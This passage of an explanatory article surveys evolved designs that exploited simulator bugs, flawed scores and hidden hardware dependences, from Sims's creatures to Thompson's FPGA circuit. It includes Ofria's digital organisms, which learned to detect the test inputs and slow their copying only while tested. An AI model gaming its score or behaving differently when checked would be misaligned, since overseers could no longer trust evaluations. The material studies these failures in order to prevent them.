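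The theory depends on protections against different disturbances competing for resources. If protection against a second disturbance requires no resources, optimising for the first does not favour removing it, although a search that never tests for the second disturbance does not favour keeping it either. Carlson and Doyle also noted that systems optimised in this way produce many small losses and a few huge ones, in a characteristic pattern called a power law. Other processes also produce power laws, so finding one in data on fires or power cuts is weak evidence that the system was optimised in this way.

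Real searches differ most seriously from Carlson and Doyle's model in their list of disturbances, because the model assumes that the designer knows what can go wrong and how often. Thompson's circuit evolved in a laboratory at one temperature, which amounts to giving every other temperature a probability of zero. In the two-region calculation, if a disturbance in the second region is given a probability of zero, the optimum allocates no resources to that region, and the loss from a disturbance there has no upper limit.

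## Case reports of evolved designs that exploited simulators

In the mathematical results, an evaluator's error is a number added to a design's true value, but in a physics simulator the error has a cause, such as a time step that is too long or a force too large for the computer to store. Random variation sometimes produces a design that triggers such a fault and scores higher because of it. Researchers have described this in swimming creatures, soft robots, aircraft brakes and clusters of carbon atoms.

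### Where the cases come from

Most of the accounts come from the 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions. The contributors of the chosen anecdotes all became co-authors, which makes fabrication unlikely, but many were recalling work from the 1990s, so some details may be unreliable. Some of the anecdotes describe legitimate designs that exceeded expectations, or resemblances to biology, rather than failures. The subjects range from GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, to evolved dance music.

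Few of these stories appeared in journals at the time. Lehman and colleagues blame the convention that a paper reports only the final, successful experiment, and point out that a bug in an earlier run usually had nothing to do with the research question. Where the researchers did publish, their papers are a better source than the retelling, and they give a different account of the lenses and the underground rocks.

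### Energy from numerical errors

Lehman and colleagues trace the speed of Karl Sims's twitching swimmers to the Euler method, which his simulator used at first. This method treats speed and force as constant during each time step. It worked well for typical motion, but its errors gave the fast-twitching creatures extra energy.

A weight on a spring is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the weight has a mass of 1, position x and speed v, and the spring pulls it back with a force of ω²x, where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. Its energy is ½(v² + ω²x²), which should stay constant. An Euler step of length h changes x to x + hv, and v to v − hω²x. When these new values go into the energy formula, the cross terms cancel, leaving

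new energy = old energy × (1 + ω²h²).

Every step therefore adds energy, and the gain per step rises with the square of the swinging frequency. With a one-millisecond step, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% more energy each second, while the energy of one that swings ten times a second grows about 50-fold. A programmer who tested the simulator only on slow movements would see almost nothing wrong. Sims's swimmers also lost energy to the water, so these figures illustrate the cause but don't show how much energy his creatures gained.

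Sims's simulator had a second flaw, in its collision code. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air, and the search for good jumpers produced creatures that did this. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes film with outtakes of unintended solutions, so the evidence for this sort of behaviour includes footage as well as recollections.

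Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step by a rule of thumb that gave shorter steps to robots with more cells, on the assumption that they would be less stable. The search could therefore make the simulation less accurate by reducing the number of cells, and it produced robots with only a few. These robots got long steps, during which a cell on the underside could pass through the floor before the simulator checked for contact. The simulator then pushed the cell out with an upward force.

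A real foot has to do work to press into a springy floor, and gets back no more energy than it put in. The simulated cell arrived below the surface without doing that work. If the floor acts as a spring of stiffness k, a cell moving down at speed v can be as deep as vh after a time step of length h. The floor's push then supplies up to ½kv²h² of free energy, so doubling the time step quadruples this maximum. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. To stop this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact, raised the minimum size and changed the rule for the time step. The same system also produced robots that crawled like inchworms and galloped like horses.

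### A braking force of zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the programs had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. The force could not exceed 360 kilonewtons on the cable or 2.8 g on the pilot. Programs were penalised for breaking these limits, so a perfect program would have had a total penalty of zero.

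Lehman and colleagues recount that nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt had expected the problem to be hard, and when he found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. When a program braked extremely hard, the calculated force was too large to store and rolled over to zero, as an old mileage counter goes from 99,999 to 00,000. The simulator then registered no stress on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity, while whole numbers wrap round, so the exact fault is uncertain. They also place the system on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt's paper describes a runway.

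The 80 programs in Feldt's paper failed on an average of 13% of 10,000 simulated landings, and the best failed on 3.9%. By that standard, near-perfect scores in the first few generations were far too good for legitimate programs, although Feldt had only a general sense of the problem's difficulty to judge them by.

The paper calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" because every evolved program depends on it. It also lists things the simulator left out, including the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretching of the tape. Feldt tested the finished programs in the same simulator, so the tests could not show whether any of them relied on those omissions.

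### Carbon atoms on a single point

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy carbon structure similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The search scored candidate structures using a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms in the same place.

Placing all 60 atoms at one point may score so well because it puts every pair of atoms at distance zero. A buckyball has 90 bonds between neighbouring atoms, but 60 atoms form 1,770 pairs. If the model assigns each pair even a tenth of the energy of a proper bond, the total equals that of 177 bonds. Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short range, but physicists who use a model only for atoms at normal distances would never notice that it was wrong at distance zero.

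The physicists changed the model to forbid overlapping atoms. The search then found new low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues cite no publication for this case and don't identify the model or which law the new arrangements broke, so readers cannot check the details.

### Lenses without a size limit

The giant lens came from an attempt at an old contest problem. In 1990 a conference of optical designers challenged its members to arrange four lenses of ordinary glass, with a combined focal length of 100 millimetres, so that they blurred a point of light as little as possible. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) quotes the rules, which required the glass to be at least 2 millimetres thick and stated that there was "no upper limit on the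 size of the lens". The programmers were therefore following the rules when they set no size limit, rather than overlooking a constraint. The organisers had presumably waived the limit because no human designer would have abused the freedom.

*Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reports a lens system 23 metres long with a blur of 0.00167 millimetres, 23% less than the 0.00218 millimetres of the best human entry. Lehman and colleagues say the design won "by a factor of two", but they may have confused it with another lens by the same group.

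A size limit would not have hurt performance. Beaulieu and colleagues had earlier capped every lens and every gap at 250 millimetres, and their search also beat the best human design, by 23% at first and by 34% after a second round of evolution. They measured the human design's blur slightly differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Their best system was still awkward, with a first lens 17 centimetres thick, but it was not absurd like the design evolved without a limit.

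In their written entry for a 2007 award, Gagné and colleagues described the design as significantly better than the human ones. They mentioned its length in their slides but not in the entry, so a reader who saw only the entry would have counted the design as a success.

The group's other lens had a fault that was much harder to see. Experts at an optics institute had spent about 40 hours designing a lens for a camera system with tight size limits, and the evolved lens was almost twice as sharp on paper. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, then simulated ordinary manufacturing errors, such as a tenth of a millimetre in lens thickness.

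| | Experts' lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in blur from the most harmful single error | 109% | 1,500% |
| Average increase over 20 simulated copies | 300% | 850% |
| Blur that 90% of copies should stay below | 32 µm | 63 µm |
| Blur that half of copies should stay below | 25 µm | 34 µm |

The evolved lens lost its whole advantage. Its score was correct for a perfect copy but did not show how much the lens depended on exact dimensions. The search did not select against this dependence because the objective did not include manufacturing errors. Twenty simulated copies are too few for precise percentages, but the gap is large. Thibault and colleagues were not surprised, since an experienced designer discards lenses with awkward shapes long before this stage. They suggested adding tolerance to manufacturing errors as a second objective.

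### Rock layouts that outscored the truth

Oil prospectors set off explosions near the surface and use the echoes to estimate how fast sound travels through each part of the ground below. *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) describes an attempt to evolve these estimates. Each candidate divided the ground into straight-sided cells and assigned each one a speed. The score, called semblance, measured how well the echoes lined up after processing, as they should if the speeds are right. Geologists trusted this measure, and it was about ten times faster to compute than a simulation of the sound waves. The search returned high-scoring layouts that an expert dismissed at a glance as jumbled piles of rock.

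In *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, Schoenauer and Sebag report that some of the absurd layouts scored better than the correct one, which the team knew because it had generated the echoes from an artificial layout. The evaluator was therefore in error, since it ranked wrong answers above the true one. Lehman and colleagues instead use the case to show that experts leave obvious requirements unstated, which would make it a missing constraint. Constraints would have helped too, but Schoenauer and Sebag found them hard to write. Any geologist knows that a layer of very slow rock does not lie between two very fast ones, yet the program had no obvious place for such a rule.

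The team alternated semblance with a slower score, which simulated the waves passing through a candidate layout and compared the result with the recorded echoes. The slower score showed no sign of the problem in coarse tests but took too long to use throughout. They ran five to ten generations on semblance, then two to five on the wave simulation, and repeated. Layouts that exploited semblance died out in the generations that used the other score. After 200 hours of computing, the best result had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three quarters of the area. Alternating scores works as long as the two have different weaknesses. The team could confirm that it had worked only because they had made up the rocks themselves and so knew the correct layout.

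### Surprising designs that were valid

Rejecting every design that looks impossible, as an engineer might do to guard against such exploits, would also discard valid designs. Lehman and colleagues describe several.

Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could switch to another gait if a leg was damaged. They described each gait by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and the program kept the fastest gait for each combination of fractions. The team assumed that no gait could have a value of zero for all six feet, but the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait met the specification without relying on any error in the physics. It might be useful to a robot with damaged feet, although Lehman and colleagues do not mention a trial of it on the physical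 machine.

Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that uses some of its inputs as an address to decide which of the others to pass on. One solution seemed to have too few rules to do the job, so they suspected a bug in the scoring. They tested the solution on every possible input, and it got them all right. Such a test is easy because a multiplexer with 3 address bits and 8 data bits, for example, has only 2,048 possible inputs. The solution needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them. A program that applied the same rules in another order might give wrong outputs. Lehman and colleagues compare the solution with Thompson's circuit, which also relied on things that nobody had specified.

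Another "valid" solution looks more fragile. Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded simulated organisms for following a trail of food and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the best result expected was one step past the end. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number. This strategy would presumably work poorly on a trail of any other length.

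Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's robots are better evidence because they were physical machines. Each had two wheels and two light sensors. The textbook way for such a robot to reach a lamp is to steer towards the brighter side, but many of the evolved robots approached it in a series of spins. Although spinning looked inefficient, it still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook method failed, and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

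A surprising result is therefore a reason to investigate the design. In these cases, the useful checks were ordinary, such as watching a video or trying every input.

### When nothing looks wrong

A bad design can also come from a search that looks normal. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, describes a student who was evolving virtual soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The best score rose over the generations and then levelled off, as it should in a healthy run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. In the video, the robot used a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

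The graph could hardly have revealed this. If a search keeps its best design, the best score can only rise or stay level, and it levels off when improvements become hard to find, whether they come from better walking or from a bug. Feldt's scores did look suspicious, because his programs became perfect so quickly.

The post warns that the same thing could happen in problems that are harder to visualise. Flying is also an unusually obvious fault. If a simulator had slightly too much friction, the evolved robot might walk convincingly on screen and slip only when someone built it.

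### Patching one fault at a time

Researchers usually deal with an exploit by repairing the fault and running the search again, which often works. After Sims repaired his simulator, the search produced many ways of moving that obeyed physical laws. Such repairs also improve the simulator, and Feldt's experience led him to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

Each repair only has to bring the inflated scores below those of the best legitimate designs, so the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. This is much easier when a fault gives designs a modest amount of unearned energy than when it can give an almost unlimited score, as overlapping atoms might.

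The harder cases took several attempts to fix. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped 7 centimetres, but others produced tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the creatures by the height reached by the block that started lowest. Scores rose nearly tenfold because the new winners, long poles with heavy blocks on top, kicked off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

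The goal was at fault both here and in the case of Sims's falling towers, so fixing the physics would not have prevented either. A tower H metres tall moves its centre of mass about H/2 metres sideways as it falls, so over a ten-second trial it averages H/20 metres per second. A 20-metre tower scores 1 metre per second even in a perfect simulator, and a taller one scores more.

Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop populations of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. At first, the system measured each new mutant in a separate test and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and programs evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs random, like those in normal running, which stopped only that trick. Programs next evolved to perform the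 tasks that earned them extra speed, but only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and could benefit from the extra speed afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors, however it did so.

A clean run after a patch is weak evidence that a simulator has no serious faults left. Even software that people have used for years can still contain them. In an Atari version of Q\*bert, a search found an unknown bug decades after the game came out, and it raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Researchers also tend to stop patching when the designs look reasonable, so the faults most likely to survive are those that produce believable designs.

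### How often it happens

Nobody knows how many searches were run in total, so the frequency of these cases can't be calculated. Ninety submissions would be 9% of a thousand searches but 0.09% of a hundred thousand. Some submissions described successes, and an unknown number of failures went unreported.

Lehman and colleagues argue that the number and variety of the stories suggest that surprises are common. One badly written program cannot explain the faults, since they occurred in simulators that different people had written over more than twenty years. Anyone starting a new search can therefore reasonably expect trouble, but an engineer cannot work out from the stories whether it occurs in one search in three or one in three hundred.

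They propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised. This would at least include people with nothing remarkable to report. It would count the elbow-walking robot but miss every failure that nobody noticed. For example, if a simulated robot walked 10% faster than its physical copy could, nobody would be surprised until someone built it.

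## Case reports of evolved circuits that depended on their surroundings

A search that builds and measures every candidate, rather than simulating it, can't exploit errors in a simulator. This approach suits electronics because a computer can rewire some chips repeatedly. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used such chips to evolve circuits that worked well in the laboratory, but some of these circuits relied on the temperature of the room or on equipment that happened to be nearby.

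### Evolving on real hardware

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands give a practical reason for testing real circuits in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*. A simulation that includes the detailed physics of semiconductors, if feasible at all, may take as long as the real trials. Simpler simulations are faster but leave more room for error. Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, mentions circuits that John Koza and colleagues evolved in a simulator but could not build because the simulator allowed extremely high currents.

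A physical chip rules out impossible currents, but it also has many properties that a simulator would leave out, such as small differences between transistors and stray capacitance (unintended storage of charge) in the wiring. A design evolved in a simulator cannot rely on these properties, but one evolved on a real chip can. If a property stays constant throughout the search, relying on it doesn't lower a design's score, and may raise it if the property does a job that would otherwise take extra components. Testing on hardware therefore removes simulator error but makes hidden dependence on such properties more likely.

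Engineers avoid such dependence by ignoring most of what a component can do. A logic gate is an amplifier whose output swings quickly to one of two extreme voltages. Digital designers make the circuit wait for that output to settle, usually by using a clock signal to time when each part reads its inputs. As Gordon and Bentley explain, the manufacturer guarantees that a design that follows these rules will behave the same way over a stated range of conditions. The Sussex researchers dropped the rules, hoping that evolution would find uses for the physics that engineers suppress.

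Hardware tests can still have evaluator errors, because instruments can also give misleading readings. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, describes circuits that were evolved to switch on and off at a chosen frequency but passed the test by running at a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of that frequency. An instrument that takes 9,000 readings a second, for example, gets the same readings from a 10 kHz wave as from a 1 kHz wave, because the faster wave completes exactly one extra cycle between readings.

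### A circuit for telling two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known circuit evolved on a real chip. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells take their functions and connections from bits stored in its memory. The chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. Eighteen bits controlled each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits (the genotype) described a complete circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so the evolutionary program could test any genotype.

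The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by counting ticks until the wave changed. Thompson provided neither a clock nor outside components that could act as a timer, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

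The search began with 50 random strings of bits. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. Earlier attempts failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for the very small improvements that evolution depends on. Each new generation kept the best circuit unchanged. Its other 49 members were offspring of parents chosen mainly from the high scorers, with an average of 2.7 mutations each.

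The run took two to three weeks. Each of 5,000 generations had 50 circuits, and each circuit was tested for five seconds, so testing alone took about two weeks. This amounted to 250,000 tests in a space of about 10^542 possible circuits. None of the first 50 circuits could distinguish the tones. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output. At generation 2,550, the output was mostly right, but with waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, after which the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

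Thompson then used a program to find which cells the circuit needed. It held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. He counted only 32 cells in the working circuit. He also found that holding some cells constant made the circuit worse, although no connected path led from them to the output. For some of these the effect was slight, such as a few stray pulses, but holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. He suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

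Later measurements showed that when the input goes high, all the loops in the circuit settle into a fixed state and stay there until it goes low again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output correctly reflects how long it was high, so something in the chip must keep a trace of the elapsed time while the circuit appears inactive. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) suggests stray capacitance, but nobody has confirmed this. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips worked. The unconnected cells probably influenced the circuit because they lay on or beside paths where the exact delay of a signal was important.

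### What happened when conditions changed

Retellings tend to make the circuit sound more fragile than Thompson's own results showed. Gordon and Bentley call it "not portable", either to another chip or to another part of the same one. In a common short version, the circuit worked only at the temperature of Thompson's laboratory.

During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 °C of about 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

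| Chip temperature | Output for 1 kHz (should be 0 V) | Output for 10 kHz (should be 5 V) |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | Brief pulses to 5 V | Steady |
| 31.2 °C | Steady | Steady |
| 43.0 °C | Steady | Brief pulses to 0 V |

At 31.2 °C the circuit had a good margin, since its output was steady at 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for anything below 1.6 kHz. Both limits rose with temperature, and by 43 °C the upper one had more than doubled, to over 10 kHz. The average output would still have distinguished the tones easily, because the pulses took up only a small fraction of the time, but a device that responded to every pulse would have made errors.

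This loss of accuracy is gradual and starts outside the conditions that the search covered. Thompson thought it was unreasonable to expect more. The temperature range is still narrow for a product, since manufacturers usually rate ordinary commercial chips for 0 to 70 °C.

To test whether the circuit depended on the particular silicon it evolved on, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score, roughly equivalent to the gap between its two average outputs shrinking from 5 volts to 4.65. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved the population back to the original region, the best circuit got worse again, but another one worked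 perfectly.

Moving a circuit within one chip is a mild test, because both regions share a power supply and a manufacturing history. Thompson later tried the circuit on another chip of the same type, and its performance fell there too. The circuit therefore did depend on its chip, but the popular account overstates this by suggesting that it was useless anywhere else.

### Radio waves, an oscilloscope and a soldering iron

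Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave without any input. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, which is hard to fit on a chip if the frequency is low. Layzell provided only ten transistors, on a board where a computer could connect them through programmable switches. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell report that 10 of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target.

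Even these circuits depended on their particular components. When the researchers swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, enough to move a 25 kHz oscillator to 17.5 or 32.5 kHz. A simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate. The switches probably also contributed to the oscillation, but the researchers could not probe the circuitry inside them.

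Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly. Their outputs were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and changed frequency rapidly. Transistors rarely start oscillating by chance, so Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start. These circuits seem to have scored well by amplifying nearby computers' radio waves, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond test to pass as a good signal. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone's hand came near.

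The radio combines two of the failures defined earlier. The scoring rewarded amplification when Layzell wanted oscillation, which is a misspecified goal. The circuits also had a hidden dependence on a transmitter that nobody had considered part of the experiment. Presumably the signal would have disappeared if someone had switched the computers off, though Bird and Layzell don't describe trying this. They were more interested that evolution had built a new kind of sensor, which they argue could hardly happen in a simulation, where the programmer decides in advance what a circuit can detect.

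In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to check their output. The oscilloscope gave current a path to zero volts, which the circuits needed. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation. This kind of dependence is very hard to detect because the fault disappears when someone connects the instrument to check for it.

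Some evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite filters on the mains supply. Once the researchers reloaded the circuits, they worked whether the iron was on or off. But they failed to start if the computer set the programmable switches in a different order from the original one. Bird and Layzell think the circuits needed some initial condition, such as a charge in a particular place, that only the original order produced. The tiny disturbance from unplugging the iron had apparently knocked them out of a state they could not return to by themselves.

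A longer test might not have revealed this, because the program that loaded the circuits might always have set the switches in the same order. The researchers learned about the iron only because someone happened to unplug it.

### Later experiments with new chips and high temperatures

Work like Thompson's became difficult after Xilinx discontinued the type of chip he used, because makers of later chips kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed this work on a cheap modern FPGA whose configuration bits other engineers had decoded. They evolved an oscillator from 96 blocks of the chip, using a population of 50 circuits over 100 generations.

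They then loaded the best circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at about 30 kHz on the third, very different from its original frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

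Whitley and colleagues also made an oscillator by hand, connecting the blocks in a sequence, and ran it on four chips. It worked on all of them, at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so the chips differed in speed by about 6% when running the same simple circuit. However, differences of some kind between chips were enough to stop the evolved oscillator.

This evidence is limited because the evolved oscillator worked poorly even on its own chip. Its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz, and its pulses came at irregular intervals. The scoring counted pulses over one second without checking that they were evenly spaced, so an irregular signal with the right total got full marks. We might expect a circuit that barely works on its own chip to fail on others. The researchers also tested only one evolved design, so its failure on two of three chips is little evidence about evolved circuits in general.

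Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were interested in temperature because they wanted electronics that could operate on Venus. In April 2004, NASA Tech Briefs described an AND gate, a circuit whose output should be high only when both inputs are high, that Adrian Stoica had evolved for 27 °C. As the temperature rose to 180 °C, the gate's output became increasingly incorrect. A new search at 180 °C found a gate that came close to the correct behaviour. The heating and the repair were both simulated, though people sometimes cite this case alongside Thompson's circuit.

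The same laboratory repeated the experiment on real chips. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues evolved three circuits at room temperature, heated the chip with a jet of hot air until each one failed, and then ran the search again while the chip was still hot. They restored a rectifier at 280 °C and an amplifier at 245 °C. A filter meant to pass a 1 kHz tone and suppress a 10 kHz one recovered only partly at 230 °C.

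| Filter | Gain at 1 kHz | Fall in gain from 1 to 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested at 27 °C | 3 dB | 14 dB |
| Same circuit at 230 °C | −12 dB | 4 dB |
| Evolved again at 230 °C | 1 dB | 7 dB |

These temperatures are close to the physical limits of silicon, so the failures don't show that evolved circuits are unusually delicate. Testing that claim would require putting a conventional rectifier and filter in the same jet of air. The experiments do show that the hot chip could still do the job with a different arrangement of components. Above 280 °C, however, its switches no longer opened and closed, so the search could not rearrange the components. The computer running the search also stayed at room temperature, but on Venus it would be hot too.

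### Evolving across several chips and temperatures

As a remedy, Thompson's original paper proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips of the same model and scoring how well it coped with all the conditions. The chips would come from separate batches, so that they differed as much as possible, and would be kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. Because the chips could work in parallel, the search would take no longer. The same idea applied to simulators is called domain randomisation.

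His first attempt used five chips. According to Gordon and Bentley, he started from the final population of the tone experiment and continued evolving it with the chips at the limits of the conditions he wanted to cover. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, went further by testing each candidate circuit on four different chips. Silva, Floriano and Goldman (2009) describe the method in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a Brazilian student report on that work. The task was again to distinguish 1 kHz from 10 kHz. The chips differed in temperature, power supply and place of manufacture, and in the region of the chip that the circuit occupied. Each candidate's score was its worst result on any of the four, so a circuit that worked perfectly on three chips but failed completely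 on the fourth would get zero, rather than the 75% an average would give. Candidates also lost points for stray pulses.

The resulting circuit worked in every condition the researchers tried. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output, and cooling to −50 °C did not affect it. Unlike Thompson's original, it also worked in an ordinary circuit simulator without any fine adjustment. This is good evidence that it no longer relied on obscure properties of a particular chip, which the simulator did not include. However, it responded more slowly, taking a few cycles to follow a change in the input tone, while the original took only half a cycle.

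However, besides varying the hardware, Thompson and Layzell supplied a 6 MHz clock signal from a crystal, which the circuit was free to use or ignore. A crystal's frequency barely changes with temperature, whereas the original circuit could measure time only with its own components, whose speed depends on temperature. The clock also makes the task much easier. The input stays high for 300 ticks at 10 kHz and 3,000 ticks at 1 kHz, so an engineer could solve the problem with a counter that raises a flag at 1,024. Some of the robustness probably came from the clock, but measuring how much would require an experiment with the four chips and no clock.

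Four chips are also too few to reliably reveal a rare problem. A design that fails on half of all chips has about a 6% chance of passing on four random ones. A design that fails on one chip in twenty has an 81% chance of passing on four and a 60% chance of passing on ten. The real risk of missing a problem is somewhat higher, because a search tries thousands of designs on the same few chips and selects those that happen to work on them. Choosing chips from different batches helps, and so does a final test on chips not used in the search. Silva and colleagues don't say whether Thompson and Layzell did such a test.

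Varying the test conditions does not always produce a general solution either. Gordon and Bentley describe attempts by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. Miller and Thomson tested candidates on only some of the 64 possible inputs, and the search found no circuit that was right for all of them, even when they used a new random selection for each generation. Generalizing across temperatures is probably easier because the effects of temperature are smooth. A circuit that works at 20 °C and at 40 °C is likely to work at 30 °C, but one that gets 3 × 5 and 5 × 5 right may still get 4 × 5 wrong.

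### Efficiency and robustness

Thompson's first circuit could be smaller because of its odd physics. He thought it reasonable to claim that it used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. The claim also depends on whether the designer may use a clock, since few engineers would attempt the task without one.

For a product that a factory copies by the million, this saving of a few dozen cells is worth very little. If every copy needed another 100 generations of evolution, as the circuit did when Thompson moved it, each would need seven hours of testing. Accepting a response that is a few milliseconds slower is better than doing that testing, unless the application needs unusually fast responses. The two-region budget calculation had a similar trade-off, since accepting a slightly higher average loss removed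 much of the fragility that Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance describes.

Dependence on a particular chip can be acceptable, or even useful, when the maker tunes each unit separately. Gordon and Bentley describe a system that used evolution to correct filters for mobile telephones after manufacture. The components in each filter differed slightly from their specification, and a search on each chip compensated for this. The maker could therefore use cheaper parts and discard fewer of them.

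Tuning each unit doesn't help with conditions that change later, such as temperature. NASA's *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* suggests evolving a set of circuits in advance, each for a small part of the temperature range, or starting a new search whenever the error passes a threshold. A set of specialized circuits might keep more of the efficiency than one robust circuit, but the device then needs a way to select the right one. A thermometer is enough for temperature, but nobody could have prepared a circuit for when the soldering iron was unplugged, because nobody knew that the iron mattered.

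## Experiments that moved designs from simulation to the real world

Thompson's tone circuit took two to three weeks to evolve because every test ran on a real chip. A walking robot might wear out long before a search of that size finished, so most robotics researchers search in a simulator and build only the best design. This saves time but introduces simulator error, which causes the reality gap between simulated and physical performance. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have studied the gap by deliberately changing a simulator and measuring how well the resulting robots work.

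### How a transfer experiment works

In these experiments, researchers evolve a design in simulation, build it, and measure the same score in simulation and in the real world. Suppose a robot walks 10 metres during the search but only 6 metres on a real floor. Part of this gap may be luck (the optimiser's curse). To measure that part, the researchers can run the winning design again in the simulator with new random starting positions. If it now walks 9 metres, luck accounts for 1 metre of the gap and the simulator's errors account for the other 3.

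A more informative experiment is to run several searches in one simulator and several in another that differs in only one respect, such as the amount of noise. If one group's robots work better when built, and there are enough robots to rule out chance, the difference between the simulators must be the cause. Case reports rarely have a comparison group, so we can't learn from Sims's twitching swimmers how much a slightly better simulator would have helped.

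The gap between simulated and real performance is also an incomplete measure of success, because a robot that stands still in both settings has no gap. Some researchers therefore judge a design only by whether the physical robot does its job reliably.

### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey ran an early experiment of this kind with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from equations fitted to measurements of the robot. They also measured its noise, meaning how much its sensor readings and wheel speeds varied when nothing else had changed. Then they evolved neural networks in the simulator to control the robot, using either no noise, the measured level of noise, or twice that level.

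The researchers evolved networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. They ran five searches for each task at each of three noise levels, 30 in all. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and marked each out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. They marked the quality of the behaviour separately.

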